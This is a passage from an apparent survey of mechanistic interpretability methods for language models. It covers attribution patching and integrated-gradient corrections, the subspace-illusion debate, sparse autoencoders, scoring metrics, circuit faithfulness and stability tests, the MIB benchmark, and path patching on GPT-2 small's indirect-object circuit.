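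Researchers have proposed several corrections. AtP* (2024) refines attribution patching by recomputing the attention weights exactly when a query or key changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder, and calculates the quadratic term without building the full matrix H. The correction helps less when the patch is large. For the saturated head, it improves the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.21. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so patching the worst few exactly could remove most of it.

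The most widely used correction is based on integrated gradients. The change in a function between two points equals the integral of its gradient along the path between them, so averaging the gradient over several points on the path avoids relying on a single point where the function may be flat. For the saturated head, five evenly spaced points between s = 6 and s = −6 (4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8) give an estimate of −1.005, within 1% of the true change.

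EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) applies this idea to a whole model. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it interpolates between the embeddings of the two prompts, averages the component's gradient over these intermediate inputs, and multiplies the average by the activation difference. Each step needs a forward and backward pass, but the number of passes does not grow with the number of components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that taking gradients at the middle of each step instead of its end makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps, without requiring more passes.

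Interpolating the whole input changes what the score measures, because the rest of the model changes along with the component. In the AND network from earlier, with output ReLU(x + m − 1), the mediator's gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so its EAP-IG score is 1/2. In the OR network the halves are reversed, and the score is also 1/2. The pure indirect effect is 0 and the total indirect effect is 1 in the AND network, and these values are swapped in the OR network. EAP-IG therefore gives something close to the average of the two effects, which is useful for ranking components but doesn't show the interaction. In MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, attribution methods such as EAP-IG were among the best at finding circuits. Exact patching of the top-ranked components still takes little compute, and it shows which of the two effects is large.

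### The subspace illusion

If models store concepts as directions, the natural mediator is a direction. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes the activation only by the part of δ that lies along v:

patched activation = M(x*) + (v · δ) v

There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to search for one. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output in the way a hypothesis predicts.

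Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this search can mislead. A patch along v works if the activation differs along v between the prompts and if changes along v affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts, one that varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and a dormant one that would affect the output but stays constant on normal prompts.

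A module with two numbers in its activation can show the effect. The first number copies the input, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, but no later computation uses this number. The second number is always 0, and the output is twice its value, so the module contributes nothing to the output on either prompt.

| What the experimenter patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
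| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (½, ½) | 1 |

In the last row, δ is (1, 0), so v · δ is 1/√2 and the patch adds (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (½, ½). The patch therefore changes the dormant number by ½, even though only the disconnected number differed. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the module passes on the input.

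MLP modules can easily contain illusory directions because many dimensions of their neuron activations have no effect on the rest of the model. GPT-2 small has at least 2,304 such dimensions in each MLP, since a matrix converts the 3,072 neuron values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect almost any MLP between two communicating components to contain an illusory direction, because the information in the residual stream also reaches the MLP's neurons.

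They tested this on the indirect-object task by looking for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They ran DAS at the last token in two places: the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found important for the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers the right name.

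| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the direction has a sizeable effect, even though patching the whole module slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of that effect. In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. No part of the stream is disconnected from every later head, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that does not affect the three name movers' queries.

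They recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can affect later computation at that position only through it. They also link the illusion to model editing. A small change to an MLP's weights can change a fact the model recalls by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in those weights.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

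Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information. Normal activations also vary in disconnected dimensions, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

Their main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. Its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the obvious faithful direction. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect. The faithful direction would therefore count as an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues applied to the MLP.

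The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that direction has 100% of the effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would weaken the effect further. The illusory direction in the same network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, keeps 40% without rescaling and 100% with it. The test cannot identify the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling, because the network has a single output number and the remainder therefore always points the same way. The layer 8 MLP has 768 outputs, so the toy example does not undermine the result there.

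Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the stream. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure, and note that a fall in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the logit difference without changing the model's prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift is large for one module because three such modules together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also note that in a second experiment, on factual recall, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may do no more than produce one particular answer. The indirect-object experiment does not have this flaw, because it was tested on new names and sentence templates.

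The two groups agree on much of the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP. A direction in the combined output of that layer's attention heads changed it 48% of the time, but the rate was 0% for each head alone and below 20% for heads 8.6 and 8.10 together. Zhang and Nanda found that patching either of those two heads individually clearly shifts the logit difference, so a head can still contribute to the answer even if it cannot change it alone.

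The remaining question is partly what counts as a mechanism. In the two-number module, patching along the direction (1, −1)/√2 changes the output by −1, which exactly cancels the effect of patching along (1, 1)/√2. One could say that the module does nothing, or that it contains two real signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation. They prefer the first reading because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. This suggests that such directions reflect the geometry of high-dimensional spaces rather than anything the MLP has learned. Grant and colleagues also consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, since it would normally require two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other.

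*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often a search ends up on such a pathway by planting hidden ones in four language models. The planted pathways were silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. When DAS could use three of the four kinds of pathway on a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successful patches worked mainly through them. Distance from normal activations, which Grant and colleagues advise reporting, did not help identify these cases. By two common measures, successes that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine successes did.

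Liu and Chen found much less cause for concern in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement relied on such neurons after they barred it from the most important directions. However, their check detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their usual range.

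### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned direction in the stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. If w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, then to first order

effect of patching along v = (v · δ)(v · w)

effect of patching the whole activation = δ · w

The effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between δ and w. If the angle between them is θ, this direction's effect relative to the whole is

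½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

The ratio is 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. At 90°, the whole activation has no effect but the halfway direction still has one, as in the two-number module.

DAS training usually rewards any increase in the effect, so it drives the search towards this maximum. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the film reviews, the direction learned at the last position after the last layer had an effect three times as large as the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the total effect, most of the excess disappeared. Makelov and colleagues' search in the residual stream also rewarded the largest possible change in the logit difference, so its extra 17 points are not evidence of a purer representation. Patching the whole activation at the same site takes one more run and gives a reference that involves no training.

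*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream into subspaces that share as little information as possible and patches them only afterwards, so the choice of subspaces does not reward a large patching effect. An illusory split should score badly on this criterion because its two parts depend strongly on each other.

### Learned features

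A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations. It rewrites each activation h as

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, and e is the error that remains. Training keeps the error small and nearly all the strengths at zero, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it describes what the module computes as well as what an activation contains.

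To patch a feature with direction d, the experimenter adds (f(x) − f(x*))d to the activation, which changes the feature's strength from f(x*) to f(x) and leaves the reconstruction error in place. If the error is dropped, the experiment also measures the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. Gradients make it practical to screen hundreds of thousands of features, and the experimenter can then run exact patches on those with the largest estimated effects.

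Mueller and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders, like probes, are correlational. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction regardless of what affects the model's output, so only intervention can show whether the model uses a feature.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such checks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Transcoder features suggested that it first identifies the state as Texas and then retrieves the capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model still gave a capital, but of the substituted state, which supports the two-step account. The experiment does not rule out that the model also links Dallas to Austin directly.

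Learned features are not always better mediators than neurons. In MIB, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons at locating the variables of a known algorithm, and DAS did best. DAS had the advantage of being trained on each task, but the illusion and the inflated effects are reasons to check results obtained this way. Sparse autoencoders don't need a hypothesis in advance, so they are more useful for finding candidates than for determining which candidate the model uses.

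## Scoring a patch and a proposed circuit

A run of GPT-2 small ends with 50,257 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce them to a single number before comparing runs. The same patch can look important on one score and negligible on another. To score a proposed circuit, the experimenter also has to choose a score, and must decide how to remove everything outside the circuit.

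### Three scores for the same patch

The simplest score is the probability of the right answer. The logit difference compares the right answer with one chosen wrong answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes every token into account, and measures how far the patched run's probabilities are from the clean run's:

KL divergence = Σ P_clean(t) × ln [P_clean(t) / P_patched(t)], summed over all tokens t

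It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a successful patch lowers it.

Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In a denoising experiment, this is the pure indirect effect as a share of the total effect. The same formula works for the other two scores.

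A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose the logits of "Mary", "John" and "the" are 3, 0 and 2 in the clean run, and 0, 3 and 2 in the corrupted run. The table gives the normalised scores of four patches to the corrupted run.

| What the patch does | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" by 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
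| Lowers "John" by 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Raises both names by 2 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Lowers "Mary" by 2 | −0.33 | −0.05 | −0.69 |

Raising the logit of "Mary" has the same effect on the logit difference as lowering the logit of "John" by the same amount. Lowering "John" scores much less if the metric is the probability of "Mary", because most of the probability that "John" loses goes to "the".

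Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because, apart from the final normalisation step, it is a linear function of the residual stream. A head that always writes the same vector therefore shifts the logit difference by about the same amount in any run. The change in probability also depends on the values of the other logits.

The choice of score affects one of the main findings on factual recall, that the last token of the subject matters most. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and added up the effects over all layers. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle subject tokens if scored by probability, but only 0.77 times if scored by logit difference. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

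### Components that hurt the right answer

In the toy example, a patch that raises the "Mary" logit by 2 and one that lowers it by 2 have equal and opposite effects on the logit difference. On probability, the harmful patch has only about a sixth of the effect of the helpful one, because the corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of 3.5%, which can't fall much further.

Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem with the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", the original answer's probability in the corrupted run averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. Their two-standard-deviation rule required a harmful head to have an effect of −0.027 or below, which meant removing about nine-tenths of that probability. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it didn't qualify, although they detected both negative heads using the logit difference.

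With noise instead of a swap, the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, and both heads were detectable. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. Probability is therefore less useful for finding harmful components when the corruption is more thorough. Noising avoids this problem because it starts from the clean run, where the right answer's probability is high enough to fall measurably.

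### What the logit difference ignores

A component that raises the logits of both names equally has no effect on the logit difference. This is often an advantage, since the score leaves out heads that make the model more likely to predict a name but don't favour "Mary" over "John". A researcher who wants to know why the model predicts a name at all needs another score.

A patch can also improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that disrupts the model and evens out the logits raises the score. In the toy example, a patch that made all three logits equal would score 0.5, even though the output would no longer contain any information about the names. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

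Other scores have different weaknesses. KL divergence picks up harmful components and changes to any token's probability, including changes unrelated to the task. The log probability of the right answer barely rises once that answer is well ahead. Accuracy changes only when a patch moves the right answer ahead of its competitors, so all the credit can go to whichever component happens to push it over that threshold. Computing several scores adds little compute, since the forward pass uses most of it.

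### Small denominators and opposite signs

Normalising makes prompts comparable, but it can produce absurd values when the clean and corrupted outputs are close together. Suppose a patch adds 0.6 to the logit difference on two pairs of prompts. If the total effects are 6 and 0.1, the normalised scores are 10% and 600%, which average 305%. Dividing the average effect by the average total effect instead gives about 20%. If the smaller total effect were −0.1, the average score would be −295%. Papers therefore need to state whether they divide before or after averaging, and the effect in logits is a useful check on the percentage.

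Averages can also hide a component's effect. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest has a mean effect of zero. A method that ranks heads by the size of their mean effect would discard this head. The mean absolute effect, or a separate mean for each type of prompt, would reveal its effect.

### Testing a circuit by removing everything else

Patching components one at a time doesn't test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient as a whole. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small by running the model on ordinary prompts and replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLP modules intact, so the result shows only whether the model needs the other heads for the task.

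If F(M) is the mean logit difference of the full model and F(C) is that of the circuit, their measure of **faithfulness** is

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, compared with a full logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that this test is a noising experiment on all the components outside the circuit. In mediation analysis, the gap is the total indirect effect of those components as a group. When the researchers repeated the test with activations from single altered prompts instead of averages, and replaced the heads outside the circuit at every position, the gap was 1.44.

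A small gap between the circuit's score and the full model's can be misleading when some components push the model away from the right answer. Suppose the helpful heads contribute 6 and the harmful ones −2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two-thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also scores 4, so it looks perfect. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the negative or backup name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the gap for the circuit they considered the better explanation.

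**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the experimenter removes the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But when K is that route, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit while the model still succeeds through the other route, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

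Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole functional groups gave small differences for their circuit and much larger ones for the simpler circuit. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09 for their circuit, or 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search, so neither circuit is complete.

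**Minimality** requires every component to matter in some context. For each component v, there should be a set K of other components for which removing v makes a large difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

In the model with two routes, removing part of one route changes nothing while the other is intact. If K is the other route and has already been removed, removing that part destroys the behaviour, so it belongs in the circuit. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed this test, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the full logit difference.

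### How the test affects the score

The same circuit can score very differently depending on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure on Wang and colleagues' circuit. In the table, an edge is a connection from one component's output to one later component.

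| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Replace activations at every position, not only where the circuit leaves a head out | Lower |
| Average over more altered prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

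Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions. The version of the test that best matched this description gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues note that such a score might have led the original researchers to a different circuit.

Which circuit is correct sometimes depends on how activations are replaced. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they compiled, rather than trained, from a known program for calculating what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Earlier work had searched for the circuit using activations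 from other inputs but scored the results against the circuit defined by zeros. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other inputs for both, three automated search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

They also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute the extreme scores mainly to the use of a ratio, which tends to be least reliable when its denominator, the full model's response, is small. However, a few small denominators cannot explain a wide spread in the middle half. A circuit that scores 50% on some prompts and 150% on others may match the model on average, but it does not reproduce the model's behaviour on those individual prompts.

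### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Fixing the procedure in advance makes it possible to compare methods for finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, supply four tasks with a set counterpart for each prompt: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Their score for a circuit C also takes account of the output when every component has been replaced:

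faithfulness = [F(C) − F(nothing)] / [F(M) − F(nothing)]

Subtracting the fully replaced model's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's score before dividing changes the result. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.8 and the fully replaced model −3.5, the result is 90% with the subtraction and 80% without it.

The benchmark scores a search method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that a method can't win just because it was tested at a favourable size. It then summarises the curve of scores against circuit size with two measures, which separate aims that earlier work often mixed. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and rewards finding components that help the task. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour.

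Suppose two methods are each scored at three circuit sizes. Both score 0 with no edges and 1 with all of them, but with half the edges, one scores 0.8 and the other 1.2. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas underneath give performance ratios of 0.65 and 0.85. The same calculation on the distance from 1 gives both methods a circuit–model distance of 0.35. The method that scores 1.2 has probably left out components that hurt the right answer, which raises its performance ratio but doesn't improve its circuit–model distance.

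These are some of the circuit–model distances on the indirect-object task, where 0 is best:

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |

A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the edges, so the random control shows that a large circuit is not necessarily faithful. Exact patching did badly on Qwen2.5-0.5B even though it measures each edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and add that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

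Both summaries give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. Circuits with more than half the edges therefore account for half the score, and those with less than 1% account for about 1%. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand should look at the left-hand end of the curve as well as the total.

MIB also keeps a private test set. For the indirect-object task, this set uses names and objects that are not in the public data, so a method cannot succeed by fitting the words it has seen.

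### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit search estimates average effects from a finite set of prompts, so a different set might produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year. For each test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the whole search on each.

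They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also recorded the circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Source of the new prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
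| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of 100 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 edges. The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

Part of the variation in an edge's effect across prompts comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was typically about half the mean. With attribution patching, which adds approximation error, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

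An average can be reliable despite this spread. With 1,000 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean. But even small errors matter when a search has to place a cutoff between edges with similar averages. Suppose two edges have true effects of 0.101 and 0.100, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.005. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a new sample would reverse the edges' order about 44% of the time. With the cutoff between them, that reversal would change the circuit even though the true effects had stayed the same.

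The circuit found also depends on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the later-year task, six of the resulting circuits had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but two of those six had a Jaccard index below 0.1 with the most typical circuit. Similar performance is therefore poor evidence that two searches have found the same mechanism. On the indirect-object task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable working circuits are.

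Wu, Tonin and Cevher reduced the variation by changing how the search scores edges. Where EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step between the prompts by the gradient at that step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in the activation during step k)

Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where its gradient is 2, and rises to 1 in the second half, where its gradient is 0. With one step for each half, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step, which gives 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 0, because the activation changed only when the output was not sensitive to it. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found by CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found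 by EAP-IG, and often more.

A better estimator cannot remove differences that exist in the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by sentence template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. An average over both groups would describe a mixture of two circuits. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and left out paraphrases for subject-verb agreement, so the two results may not conflict.

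### What a study should report

A study needs to report both the uncertainty of its average effect and how much the effect varies between prompts. For the heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues give the effect as 1.44 ± 0.08, a 95% confidence interval from 1,000 pairs of prompts. The average is precise, but the interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 between pairs. If the effects were normally distributed, about one pair in eight would have an effect of the opposite sign. For another comparison, Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that the result held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, which is more informative about individual prompts than a confidence interval.

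A confidence interval meant to cover new kinds of sentence should resample whole templates, because prompts from one template are not independent evidence about other templates. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Researchers should also report the search settings, the replacement activations and the order of averaging, because each can change the result.

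Selecting components and measuring their effects require separate sets of prompts. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05 logits. If the errors were independent and normal, the largest estimate would still average about 0.13 logits. Measuring the head with the largest estimate again on new prompts would remove this bias. For example, after an exploratory study of how pairs of heads combine, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* fixed its criteria in advance and used 24 new prompts from eight previously unused templates.

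A score also needs a comparison with components chosen without regard to the task. For a circuit, these can be many random sets of the same size, as in the benchmark. Sets drawn from the same layers as the circuit are a stricter control, because a head's depth alone may affect its score. The study of head pairs used control heads from layers 0 to 3, whereas the S-inhibition heads under test were in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference could have come from the heads' depth rather than their function. The researchers also repeated their runs with a different order and batch size to measure rounding error. All 281 results for the published pairs were more than ten times as large as this error, but only 111 of the 268 control results were, and the researchers reported the comparison as unresolved.

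## Following an effect along particular routes

Patching an early attention head can change the input of every later component, because they all read from the residual stream. If the logit difference then falls by 2, the drop may come from what the head itself adds to the logits, from a later head that uses its output, or from a long chain of heads and MLPs. Measuring path-specific effects separates these possibilities by letting a change pass along some connections but not others.

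### Changing what each function receives

In a small network with z = x, w = z + x and y = z + 2w, the input X reaches the output Y by three routes: X→Z→W→Y, X→Z→Y and X→W→Y. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises z to 1, w to 2 and y to 5.

Patching z to 1 while x stays at 0 gives w = 1 and y = 3. This value of y combines effects along two routes, because z feeds both w and y. Holding w at 0 would leave only the route X→Z→Y. But holding variables fixed cannot isolate the route X→Z→W→Y, because both z and w must change along it.

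Pearl's solution is to control the values that each function receives. The experimenter chooses a set of arrows in the causal graph. Each function then receives changed values along the chosen arrows and reference values along the others. For X→Z→W→Y, this gives

z = x = 1

w = z + x* = 1 + 0 = 1

y = z* + 2w = 0 + 2 = 2

where x* and z* are the reference values, both 0. The function for w receives the changed z, while the function for y receives the reference z. The path-specific effect is the result minus the output on the reference input, here 2 − 0 = 2.

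The table repeats the calculation for each route, and then for a second network whose output is ReLU(z + 2w − 3).

| Route carrying the change | Values that y receives | Effect on z + 2w | Effect on ReLU(z + 2w − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Z→W→Y | z = 0, w = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X→Z→Y | z = 1, w = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X→W→Y | z = 0, w = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | z = 1, w = 2 | 5 | 2 |

In the first network, the three effects add up to the total of 5. In the second, no single route lifts z + 2w above the threshold of 3, so each has an effect of 0, although the total effect is 2. If we instead start the second network from x = 1 and return one route at a time to its reference value, the output falls by 2, 1 and 2, which adds up to 5. Neither set of effects adds up to the total because, as with a single mediator, there is interaction.

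### Path patching in a transformer

Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for transformers called path patching. It measures the connection from one attention head, the sender, to a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and store the activations from both.
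2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the altered prompt. Freeze every other head at its original activation, and record the value that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the sender left alone, but set the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally.

The difference between the last run's output and the original output measures the connection's effect. In the linear network above, let z be the sender, w the receiver, x = 1 the original input and x = 0 the altered one. Step 2 gives w = 0 + 1 = 1. Step 3 combines this with the original z = 1, so y = 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 5. Patching only the connection from z to w therefore lowers the output by 2, whereas ordinary patching of z would lower it by 3.

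Path patching usually runs the model on the clean prompt and corrupts a single route, which makes it a noising experiment. Patching the receiving head's query or key input shows whether the sender influences where that head attends, and patching its value input shows whether the sender influences what it copies.

Procedures with this name differ in which routes they block. Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads but recompute the MLPs, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through MLPs. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) freezes all components off the tested path. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes none of them, and notes that its score therefore doesn't establish direct communication between two heads. Suppose a sender adds 1 to a quantity in the stream, and a head between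 it and the receiver responds by subtracting 1. The receiver's input changes by 1 if the middle head is frozen, but stays the same if that head is free to respond.

Experimenters can also intervene on attention. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) blocks the route from one input token to the positions where a model writes its answer by setting the attention scores between them to −10⁹, which makes the attention weights zero. This shows at which layers the model needs access to the token. Replacing the token's keys and values with those from another prompt keeps the route open and tests what information passes along it.

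### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backwards

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head in each pair has three inputs, which makes 28,512 possible connections, even before distinguishing token positions. Wang and colleagues avoided testing them all by starting at the logits and working backwards, looking at each stage only for heads that feed into those they had just found. Their altered prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones, and they averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

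| Receiver | Position of the senders | Main senders found |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | "to" | Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Name movers' queries | "to" | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" | Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0; induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | Second "John" | Duplicate token head 0.10; induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 |
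| Induction heads' keys | "and" | Previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |

Wang and colleagues chose the name movers' queries for the second stage by ruling out their values and keys. The values appeared only to copy names, and the keys at "Mary" could not depend on which name would be repeated, because the second "John" comes later in the sentence. When they patched the routes from all four S-inhibition heads to these queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

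A head's effect can depend on which input of the receiving head it passes through. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values, but appear to have the opposite effect through the keys. Patching either head as a whole would show only the net effect.

A backward search can miss routes that are inactive in the normal model. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after they disabled the three name movers and repeated the first stage. The search can also miss a route of many weak connections, because each stage follows only the strongest ones.

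### Testing many routes together

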